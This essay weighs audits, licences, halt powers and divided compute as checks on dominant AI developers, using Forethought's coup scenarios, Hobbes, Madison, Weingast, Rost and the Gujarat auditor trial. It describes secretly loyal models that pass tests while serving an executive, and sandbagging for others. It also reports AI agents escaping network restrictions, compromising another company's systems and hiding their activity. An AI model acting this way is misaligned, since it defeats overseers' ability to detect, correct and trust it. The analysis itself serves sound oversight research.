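# Whether audits, licensing and divided compute can prevent abuse of power by dominant AI developers

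## What abuse by a dominant AI developer would look like, and what a check can do about it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 a handful of companies build them. Developers train and run these models on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, and each new model takes an enormous amount of it. The leaders of these companies answer to boards, courts, customers and regulators, much as other executives do. Some researchers worry that the systems will become powerful enough to free those leaders from these constraints.

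Most of the proposed remedies are partial checks, meaning outside or divided powers that can inspect, refuse or stop some of what a developer does without running the developer. They include outside audits, licences, legal powers to halt a model, and dividing control of compute among several parties. Whether such checks can restrain a company stronger than the people checking it is an old question that remains open. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that divided power fails and that only an undivided authority can keep order.

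A developer is dominant when its AI systems, its compute or its customers' dependence on it give it power that rivals and regulators cannot easily match. Its leaders abuse that power when they use it to break or escape the law, coerce others or take political control. Charging high prices or outselling rivals does not count as abuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, describes a scenario in which the chief executive of a leading AI company replaces most of the engineers with AI systems that follow instructions. The executive tells those systems to build the next model so that it behaves impeccably in tests but serves the executive's interests everywhere else. That model helps build its successor, which also serves the executive, and after a few generations the armed forces are buying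 robots whose software descends from these models.

Nothing in that story malfunctions, and no customer breaks the rules. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps, so this was an accident. A criminal who uses a public model to write ransomware is misusing a product. In both cases, the company's management has good reason to want the problem fixed and can order the fix, but in a case of abuse, the person who would normally give that order is the source of the problem.

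### How concentrated the field is

In April 2025, Forethought reported that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held first place on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. The top of the field looks much the same at the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the public models with 65 points on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* places models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities.

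The lag between open-weight models and the leading proprietary ones is a rough measure of how exclusive the leaders' capabilities are, because developers of open-weight models publish the parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that export controls on chips and new defences against copying could leave Chinese developers, who make many of these models, nine months behind.

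On any of these figures, the leaders are months ahead of what the public can download, but they also hold back some of their models, which makes that lead less reassuring. On 24 November Axios reported, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*). That month an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the help of one of these models, a version of Claude. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Their motive is safety, but doing so would leave the strongest systems in the hands of the companies that made them.

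Money is concentrated too. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion the quarter before, and more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* also puts the company's spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Very few would-be rivals could commit that much. But these commitments also make Anthropic dependent on its suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists about $161 billion for Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion for Amazon. Google is also a competitor. Anthropic's dependence on these companies is one reason to look for a check among them.

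### Three routes to a seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. All three of their routes require systems well beyond those of April 2025, when they wrote. Presidents and generals could also use these routes, and some suit a president better than a chief executive.

One route to abuse is to staff an institution with AI workers loyal only to its head. It begins innocently, when an organisation automates jobs to keep up with competitors. Somebody then has to decide what the systems do when instructions, law and ethics conflict, and the head of the institution has both the authority and the motive to press for obedience. Forethought imagines a company whose new AI engineers follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but management replies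 that these would hurt productivity. The finished system will therefore follow unethical but legal orders, which may include tampering with the next model. A head of state can do something similar openly, by insisting as commander-in-chief that military robots obey presidential orders.

The executive in the opening example relies on a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency of an AI model to serve a particular person or group while appearing neutral. They first need obedient AI developers, then a model with the loyalty built in, then successors that inherit it, and finally customers in government and the military. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty at every stage, because their AI tools may be weaker than the company's and the company may not let them examine the model's internals or training data. Inspection at the point of sale comes late, since a compromised system inside the company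 may already have put great effort into getting its successors through the tests. Davidson told the podcast host Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that capturing 10 per cent of an automated army could be enough for a coup if the other 90 per cent did nothing by default in a crisis.

Davidson said in the same interview that this would be hard. A president can demand loyal machines publicly and claim a legitimate reason, whereas a company has to hide what it is doing, possibly for years. Someone might keep a copy of the model and run a better test on it five years later. Training records might survive. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems, and its contractors would review the designs. Filan added that an executive who can build a model that hides its goals from everyone else should wonder what it is hiding from the executive. Davidson was not convinced, because the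 company could keep its best tests out of the model's training, but he granted that a company with this worry would hesitate to push its AI into the military. If the risk of being caught later does deter companies, a rule requiring developers to keep old models and training records would help deter abuse even before auditors can find anything in them.

The remaining route is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. One company can gain such access as rising costs reduce the number of competitors and the leader's AI speeds up its own research. Forethought argues that a lead of a few months could then mean an enormous gap in capability. Exclusive access can also arise inside a company, when management restricts dangerous capabilities for good reasons and the chief executive claims an exemption. People with such access could hack military systems, plan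 a political campaign with help that no opponent can match, or design weapons in secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company for monopoly, and the company's chief executive responds with an army of small drones built in its automated factories.

A company has exclusive access to its own models by default, so it starts furthest ahead on this route. Access alone may not be enough, however. When Filan asked about it, Davidson said that a head of state would most likely use exclusive access to get loyal systems installed, and that a coup without those systems would depend heavily on what superintelligent AI could do with a small amount of physical equipment. Hacking ability, for example, is not exclusive yet. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes into working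 attacks before users had received the updates.

The routes also reinforce one another. Obedient AI engineers can build secret loyalties into models, and a secretly loyal model can do its best work for one person while underperforming for everyone else.

### Staff who can refuse

Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson cites Ghana, where a military regime became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back. A regime with sufficiently capable AI could use it to replace the people who had stopped cooperating.

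The same holds on a smaller scale inside an AI company. Forethought judged in 2025 that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model took so much technical work that someone would very probably notice. An engineer who notices can object, refuse, resign or talk to a reporter, and people at these companies do. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. The Axios report appeared two months later. These were warnings about safety, and management still made the decisions, but the public knows about the stronger internal models largely because staff talked.

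Automation weakens this check by reducing the number of people who have to be involved in a plan. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to a Financial Express report on the company's filing. Over the preceding year revenue grew by about 1,200 per cent, while headcount grew by about 170 per cent, to some 5,300. These figures are far from proof that staff have lost their influence, because the workforce nearly tripled and writing code is different from deciding what to build. But a plan involving fifty engineers is hard to keep secret, and the developer doesn't have to persuade an employee to do a task that an AI system does instead.

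Forethought proposes, among other measures, training AI systems to refuse any request to plant a secret loyalty or get around security controls. This safeguard depends on the developer it is meant to restrain, because the developer does the training.

### The proposed checks, and who could remove them

Forethought has a long list of other measures. Developers should:

- write rules against helping with coups into the documents that govern their models' behaviour and into government contracts;
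- let independent auditors look for secret loyalties, with access to model internals and training data;
- adopt security controls that bind even senior executives;
- disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute;
- share powerful capabilities with several independent parties.

Governments should make these measures compulsory, build their own technical expertise, and buy military AI from more than one supplier. They should also avoid merging all development into a single project unless other dangers require it, because that would make secret loyalties harder to detect and exclusive access more likely.

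Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that "a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations" on the way to seizing power. They reply that no single party can remove some measures, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. Of these two, only government oversight restrains a developer, because terms of service bind the government as a customer and the company that wrote them can rewrite them. They also argue that it is harder to find excuses for scrapping measures that barely reduce productivity, which is plausible but assumes that the leader needs an excuse.

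Forethought's better reply is that many people who would take power if it came easily would never work for years to get it. A check that can be removed can still stop these opportunists, as an ordinary lock stops most thieves. Nobody knows how many potential usurpers are opportunists, and Forethought offers no evidence. The argument therefore supports Forethought's limited claim that checks would lower the risk, but it gives little reason to think they would stop a determined chief executive.

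### A test for any check

Measures are hard to judge without a standard for what a check has to do. Rosenbacke and colleagues supply most of one. They were writing about the pace of AI development and the loss of human control, not coups, but their definition of control also applies here. They say control requires identifiable people who can notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what was decided. Those people must also stand to lose something if they fail to act. The power to warn or to publish an audit does not amount to control. They also propose testing any supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. Together, these criteria give five questions to ask of any check on a dominant developer.

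1. Can the checker detect the problem?
2. Can the checker challenge the decision, so that someone has to answer?
3. Can the checker stop the action?
4. Can the checker reverse it afterwards?
5. Can the developer dismiss the checker?

Detection is useful only if it comes in time. In the OpenAI incident, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. The agents had tried to hide their activity, but the engineers had full access, and nothing suggests that management was working against them. An auditor looking for a loyalty planted in a model on the chief executive's orders could not count on either advantage.

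A power to stop also needs a record of use. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a stop nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact", and give Credit Suisse as an example. The Swiss banking supervisor had broad powers and used many of them over the years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Some actions cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights or, perhaps, giving secretly loyal software control of an army. For these, the fourth question becomes part of the third, and the checker has to act beforehand.

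The fifth question matters more here than in *Who Can Say No?*. One of the paper's main proposals, to assign a named person to every consequential decision, is a sensible remedy for carelessness but does much less when that person is the chief executive and the decision is deliberate. Dismissal can also take less obvious forms than a sacking. A company can stop paying, add exceptions to an access agreement until they cover everything important, or withdraw from the contract and move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract binds least when the stakes are highest, and conclude that lasting oversight will need legislation. They also acknowledge that no theory they cite shows their measures will work, and that three of the four develop tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

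Employees do well on the first two questions because they see the work and can object to it. They can sometimes stop something by refusing to do it, but only while the company needs them to do it, and the company can dismiss all of them. Outside evaluators see less, though Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give some of them the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described anyone outside the company with the power to stop its work.

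## Hobbes's argument that divided authority cannot last, and the replies to it

Suppose a law gave someone outside an AI company the power to stop its work. Sooner or later the two would disagree about whether a stop was justified, and a third party would have to settle the dispute. But the third party could also be mistaken or corrupt, so it would seem to need a supervisor too. Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) during the English civil wars, thought this chain of supervisors could end only with an authority that nobody can overrule.

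### The argument of *Leviathan*

Hobbes describes life without government in chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*. He sets out the powers a government needs in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, and the causes of its collapse in chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*. Standard Ebooks publishes all three in modern spelling. In outline, the argument goes like this:

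1. People are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining forces with others.
2. Equals who want the same thing become enemies, and because neither can trust the other, each has reason to strike first.
3. Without a power strong enough to frighten everyone, people are therefore in a state of war, which includes the time between battles.
4. To escape it, they need a judge who can settle every dispute and enforce the verdict. Where there is no such judge, they go back to fighting.
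5. The powers that keep the peace are useless apart. Courts achieve nothing without soldiers to enforce their rulings, and soldiers achieve nothing without money.
6. Bodies that share these powers will fight over them and destroy each other.
7. Whoever can judge and punish the sovereign is the real sovereign. If that judge has to answer to another judge, then the other judge is the real sovereign, and so on without end.
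8. So somebody must hold all these powers and answer to nobody.

Hobbes thinks the sovereign can be one man or an assembly, with the same powers either way. He objects only to dividing those powers among bodies that can block one another. In chapter 29 he describes a state where a general assembly controls taxes, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He calls this three factions and denies that it is a government at all. In chapter 18 he blames the English Civil War on the belief that king, Lords and Commons each held a share of power.

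The United States has had roughly this arrangement since 1789, which counts against Hobbes's argument, although a defender could point to the American Civil War. Hobbes also expected the English to agree, once peace returned, that the powers of government are inseparable, at least until they forgot the miseries of their own civil war. Parliament instead put lasting limits on the crown in 1689, and the two have not gone to war since. So divided powers can last, although they can also destroy each other.

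The regress argument also has a gap, because even if someone must have the final say in every dispute, it need not always be the same body. A court can have the last word on what a law means, a parliament on what the law will be, and voters on who sits in parliament. Hobbes answers this in a passage about church and state. He argues that a church that decides what counts as sin in effect decides what counts as law, so its subjects have two masters who may give them conflicting orders. More generally, bodies with separate jurisdictions can disagree about where the boundary between them lies, and Hobbes asks who decides then.

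Hobbes also knew that readers would worry about living under a ruler with unlimited power. He replied that no government does as much harm as a civil war, and that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength comes from theirs.

### Locke on foxes and lions

John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), agreed that people need a common judge, but used this premise to argue against absolute rule. He reasoned that two people with no judge between them are in the state of nature, and that an absolute ruler and each subject are therefore in it too, because nobody can hear a subject's complaint against the ruler. Subjects are worse off than in the ordinary state of nature, where they could at least defend themselves, because they now face an opponent who is armed with power and corrupted by flattery.

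Locke writes in section 93 of the Second Treatise that people would accept such a bargain only if they were foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes and yet "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He grants that an absolute ruler will provide courts for quarrels between subjects, but an owner also keeps his working animals from hurting one another, because they bring him profit. Such protection lasts only while the subjects' labour is worth having, so it is a poor guarantee against a ruler or company whose factories and army run on AI. Hobbes's assurance that rulers need strong subjects fails for the same reason.

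Hobbes could still answer Locke that civil war is worse than tyranny, so they disagree about which danger is greater. With AI, one danger comes from criminals, careless developers and companies racing one another, and the other comes from whoever ends up in charge of all the strongest systems. People who favour a single AI project, or what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the top), have to show that the first danger is worse.

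Locke says less about how to build a better government. He wants a collective legislature whose members must obey the laws they make, and he lets the people judge whether it has betrayed them. A Hobbesian will ask how a scattered people can reach a judgment, and what happens when they disagree.

### Madison's design

James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed US Constitution, gives a more practical reply. Madison doubts that written rules will keep the branches of government within their limits. He argues that each branch needs the legal means to resist the others, and that its officials need a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he writes. An official who wants to keep an office will defend its powers.

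For this to work, the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and they should not depend on another branch for their pay, since their independence in everything else would otherwise be "merely nominal". Madison makes an exception for judges, whom other branches may appoint, because permanent tenure soon destroys any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. This suggests that who can dismiss and pay an AI auditor matters more than who selects it. A company could help choose its auditor without much harm if it could never replace the auditor or cut the fee. An auditor who hopes the company will renew its contract next year is in a much weaker position.

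Madison also says that the means of defence must match the danger of attack, but he admits that the branches can't all be equally strong and that in a republic the legislature predominates. His remedy is to weaken the legislature by dividing it into two houses, with different elections and different principles of action, and to strengthen the executive. He hesitates to do the latter through an absolute veto, the obvious method, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggests an alliance between the executive and the weaker of the two houses instead.

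Any official with the power to halt an AI model could fall into the same two faults, timidity and abuse. The Swiss banking supervisor showed timidity when it never used its strongest powers on Credit Suisse. Abuse is harder to guard against, because an official who can stop a company for good reasons can also threaten to stop it for bad ones. Requiring two bodies with different interests to agree to a stop would reduce that danger but make timidity more likely.

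Madison considers a solution close to Hobbes's, an authority independent of society that protects the weak from the strong. He calls it a "precarious security" because such an authority may side with the oppressors or turn on everyone. He prefers a society with so many different interests that an unjust majority cannot easily form. He also believes that setting rival interests against each other works in private affairs as well as public ones, so extending the method to companies is reasonable.

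He doesn't explain why a branch of government that has lost an argument would give way. A president controls more soldiers than a court does, so the court can prevail over a president who ignores it only if other people care enough to take its side and expect others to do the same.

### Who stops the regress

The philosopher Jean Hampton found a reply to the regress in Hobbes's own theory. Her *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) notes that Hobbes never lets people give up the right to defend their lives. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he also says that a person who has lost the sovereign's protection may look for it anywhere. Subjects must therefore judge for themselves whether obeying is still safe. If enough of them decide that it isn't, the sovereign loses the soldiers and taxes that his power depends on. The subjects are then the final judges under Hobbes's own rule that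 whoever can judge and punish the sovereign is the real sovereign. This makes the ruler's power conditional, although Hobbes's argument was meant to establish that it is absolute.

Hampton later argued that modern democracies make use of this fact. Their citizens accept rules about who decides what, including a procedure for removing the people in charge. The regress then ends in this shared practice, with no person or assembly at the top. When two bodies disagree about the boundary between their powers, the winner is the one whose claim enough officials and citizens recognise.

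This is a good answer to Hobbes, but it depends on people coordinating. The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled the problem of coordination in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). A ruler faces two groups, A and B, and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. The ruler can respect both groups or take something from one. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. A group that resists always loses something by doing so, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join in.

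Some made-up numbers, which are not Weingast's own, show how this works. Each group has 10 when the ruler respects it, and the ruler has 2. A ruler who robs A gains 4 at A's expense. Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, A gets its property back and the ruler falls and is left with nothing. After the ruler has moved against A, the outcomes are:

| What the groups do | A | B | Ruler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
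| Neither resists | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Only A resists | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Only B resists | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Both resist | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Whatever A does, B gets 10 by standing aside and 9 by resisting, so it stands aside. A can predict this, and resisting alone would reduce A's 6 to 5, so A gives in as well and the ruler keeps the 4. Both reason correctly and neither is fond of the ruler, but B has nothing to gain by defending A.

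B can have a reason to resist if the game goes on for many rounds. Suppose the two groups agree on a line that the ruler must not cross. If the ruler crosses it against either group, both are to resist, and a group that stands aside loses the other's help from then on. Standing aside saves B 1 now, but lets the ruler take 4 from B in every later round. Let d be the value to B of a gain in the next round, as a fraction of the value of the same gain today. Resisting is worthwhile for B if 4d/(1 − d) is at least 1, which means d must be at least 1/5. A clever ruler will offer B half of the loot. B then gains 3 now by standing aside, so resisting is worthwhile only if d is at least 3/7. If B is patient enough, the ruler expects to lose and leaves both groups alone.

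Patience isn't enough, though. If each group expects the other to stand aside, then standing aside is still the best choice for both, and the ruler can rob A forever. The agreed line matters because it gives both groups the same expectation about when to act. Weingast's main historical case is England in the 1680s. The Tories put up with the crown's moves against the Whigs until James II threatened the Tories too. After the revolution of 1688, the two parties agreed on what a king may not do, and later kings mostly kept to it.

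This also answers Hobbes's question about boundaries between jurisdictions. A constitution doesn't need a supreme enforcer if enough people can recognise a violation and expect one another to respond. But a vague boundary is dangerous even when everyone means well, because A and B may disagree about whether the ruler has crossed it.

### Which premises apply to a company

Hobbes argued against checks on the sovereign but approved of checks on companies. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he writes that a corporation's power is always limited by the sovereign, through law and letters patent (public charters). The sovereign can fine a corporation or dissolve it, which for an artificial body amounts to capital punishment. Members with a grievance take it to the sovereign's judges, since the corporation is only a fellow subject. They may also publicly record their dissent, which nobody may do in a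 sovereign assembly.

A licence for an AI developer resembles letters patent, so a consistent Hobbesian has no objection to one. The regress doesn't begin at this level either, because an auditor can report to a regulator, a company can appeal to a court, and the same state has authority over all of them. Hobbes's argument supports a single AI project only if we add a premise, such as that the companies have grown too strong for the state to control, or that their rivalry has become a kind of war.

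Hobbes worried that companies might grow dangerous. In chapter 29 he compares corporations to worms in a man's entrails, because they are "many lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater". He objects to their great number and doesn't mention their size. Other dangers on his list more closely resemble a dominant developer. One is a town big enough to raise and pay for its own army. Another is a monopoly that collects the nation's money in a few private hands, which he likens to pleurisy. He also warns of the popular subject with an army, such as Julius Caesar, who made himself master of both senate and people. The chief executive in Forethought's scenario, whose secretly loyal software runs the army's robots, would have similar military power without needing to be popular.

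In chapter 22, Hobbes also treats private citizens who keep more servants than their estate and lawful business require as an unlawful faction, because people protected by the state don't need a private force. A modern company could hide surplus AI workers much more easily than thousands of surplus employees, so Hobbes's objection is a 'precedent' for Forethought's proposal that developers disclose how they use their compute.

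Hobbes's claim that the powers of government are useless when separated is the premise that applies best to AI oversight. An auditor who finds a secret loyalty needs somebody to order a halt, and whoever gives the order needs somebody to enforce it. If any of the three is missing, the others are of little use. Hobbes says in chapter 18 that covenants are only "words and breath" without the public sword behind them, and an AI company's voluntary agreement with its auditors is such a covenant. Separate bodies can still do the auditing, judging and enforcing, provided each can rely on the next to act.

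Hobbes's claim that divided powers destroy each other applies poorly to AI oversight. Two regulators who block each other may delay a good model or let a bad one through, but they won't start a civil war. The more realistic danger is that the company exploits their differences, as the ruler does in Weingast's game. It might offer one agency early access while defying another, or give its largest customers good terms while cutting off a smaller one. Here too, it would help to agree on a line in advance. Regulators and large customers could announce that they will all act if, for example, a developer refuses to give an auditor access to its model weights. They should choose a violation that everyone can see, as a refusal is. A rule against secret loyalties alone would give them no signal to act on, because the loyalties are hidden.

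All this assumes that the state is stronger than the company. Da Silva's *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022), based on interviews with corporate security chiefs and other executives, notes that a multinational is not subject to any single sovereign and can influence legislation differently in each country where it operates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) predicts that AI will weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because private organisations adopt the technology faster and constitutional rights restrict the state's use of it more than theirs. For instance, an employer could secretly run a lie detector on a video of an employee's face, while the Fifth Amendment protects a suspect from self-incrimination.

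This is a forecast, and the essay contains some evidence against it. It cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and the telegraph helped the US federal bureaucracy grow between 1817 and 1905 by making distant officials easier to monitor. AI might strengthen governments in the same way. The essay also expected AI to spread widely through the private sector, which is different from one company pulling ahead. For now, a government with a court order can arrest a chief executive or cut the power to a data centre, and no AI company has comparable power over a government.

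### Checks that fail together

Rough equality is the premise that AI puts most in doubt. In chapter 13 of Leviathan, even the strong have reason to want a government, because weaker people can still kill them. Madison also writes that stronger individuals accept a government that protects the weak because they are uncertain about their own condition. A party with nothing to fear from the others lacks this motive. Weingast's result also requires that the two groups can defeat the ruler together. If the ruler would win anyway, resisting only lowers each group's payoff by 1, even if the groups agree on which acts to resist.

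Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes an extreme hypothetical case of such inequality, in which a superintelligent AI has a limited role in government, such as monitoring treaty compliance. Human institutions have the legal right to override the AI, and it is at least trying to do its job. Rost asks whether this arrangement could meet six requirements that people normally apply to unelected bodies: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, a limited scope, and the ability of the wider system to survive a failure.

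Rost first tries the requirements on existing institutions, where the experts know more than their overseers, but not overwhelmingly more. A central bank that explains its decisions poorly still has to answer to a legislature, which can question its governors with the help of staff economists. Politicians can replace those governors even if their answers are evasive. Because these checks are independent, a weakness in one does not disable the others. Rost's example of a much stronger authority that accepted correction is the Roman dictator, who received full powers in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But a dictator lived among people who could watch him, judge his conduct and punish him for overstaying.

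Rost argues that three of the six requirements fail together when the AI is far more capable than its overseers, because all three depend on humans being able to assess the AI for themselves. Legitimacy requires that citizens can follow the reasons for a decision, accountability requires that an oversight body can evaluate the AI's performance, and freedom from domination requires that people can contest what the AI does. The remaining requirements are hard to meet for other reasons. For example, the AI's remit tends to grow because legislatures keep giving more work to whoever does it best.

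How much protection several checks provide depends on whether they fail independently. If each of three independent checks misses one abuse in five, all three will miss the same one less than one time in a hundred. If they all rely on the same inadequate tool, they may all miss it one time in five. Checks on an AI company could easily share a weakness like this. If an auditor fails to find a secret loyalty, a regulator who relies on the auditor's report won't learn of it, and neither will the judge who hears the case.

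Rost's argument is partly true by definition, because he calls an inequality "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain the usual checks. His more informative claim is that several of these checks fail at the same point. He supports this by analysing what each check requires, but gives no case in which it has happened. He also concedes that several AIs checking one another might do better than the single AI he considers.

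A company differs from the authority Rost imagines in ways that mostly favour the overseers. Its leaders are human, and much of what outsiders don't know about its models is secret rather than beyond their understanding. Rost himself distinguishes the two, using the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer treated the method as a trade secret, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it on condition that they received warnings about its limits. The program was a simple statistical model that anyone with access could have examined. A legislature can end this kind of secrecy by ordering a company to open its records, but open records won't be enough if the model's reasoning is beyond human understanding.

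Still, Rost thinks the pattern applies wherever the gap between a system and its overseers widens faster than interpretability tools can close it. A developer that keeps its best models to itself may produce such a gap. Giving auditors those models would narrow it, as long as the models don't share the loyalty the auditors are looking for. Officials can also freeze a bank account or shut down a data centre without knowing how a neural network works, so these powers could still work if every audit failed. But officials would still need someone to tell them when to use these powers.

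## Evidence from other industries: pollution auditors in Gujarat and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators in many industries rely on private auditors, or on a company's own employees, to report problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomised trial to find out how honest pollution auditors were and what would make them more honest. In the United States, the aviation regulator relied on Boeing's employees to help certify the 737 MAX, and congressional investigators later worked out what had gone wrong.

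### Auditors hired by the factories they audit

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to send a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to take air and water samples. Auditors needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify any auditor it caught cheating.

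By 2009 the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The board hardly used the reports. Manufacturers sued to have the scheme scrapped, complaining that the board never acted on the reports. In 2010 the High Court refused and ordered the board to act on them, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

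Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried out a different system together with the board. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
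3. Staff from engineering colleges turned up unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and near the end the colleges took repeat measurements at some of those too. Auditors under the old system had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Auditors had also placed 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, a range that makes a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely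 showed a plant within the limit.

The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the particulate limit when the true figure was 14 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement came from the terms of the job, not from finding more honest auditors.

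Plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants account for part of this drop. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

However, the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the board rarely took strong action against small violations. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with over 70 per cent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. The worst polluters cleaned up because they had reason to fear an honest report, while the moderate ones mostly carried on as before. This fits Hobbes's claim that judging achieves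 little without enforcement.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think each would have been weak alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no repeat measurements can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Repeat measurements do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. The evidence is strongest for paying auditors for accuracy, because the pollution they reported jumped just when the bonus began. The trial also lasted only two years, and the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually have struck deals with the auditors.

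### Who pays and who appoints

In every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. Accountants and credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left this requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Gujarat's experience suggests it wouldn't have been enough. Plants there had to change auditors every three years, but the auditors still misreported because the next client also wanted a lenient report.

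A good reputation can counteract this if clients value it, and auditors have more of a reputation to protect when there are few of them. But a few large agencies dominated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and Duflo and colleagues conclude from such cases that concentration doesn't keep auditors honest without supervision. An AI auditor would be in a worse position, because there are so few frontier developers that losing one client could mean losing much of the market.

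Gujarat later adopted part of the new system. In March 2015 the board introduced software that assigns auditors at random, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds such evaluations, confirms that the board also took up the recommendation to fix the fee in advance. The plants still pay for the audits, which is an acceptable compromise if the harm comes from a client's power to choose the auditor and bargain over the fee. It also fits the lesson drawn earlier from Madison, that a company's money is less dangerous when the company can't withhold it. No one has repeated the trial under the permanent rules, so we don't know whether auditors are as accurate as they were in the trial.

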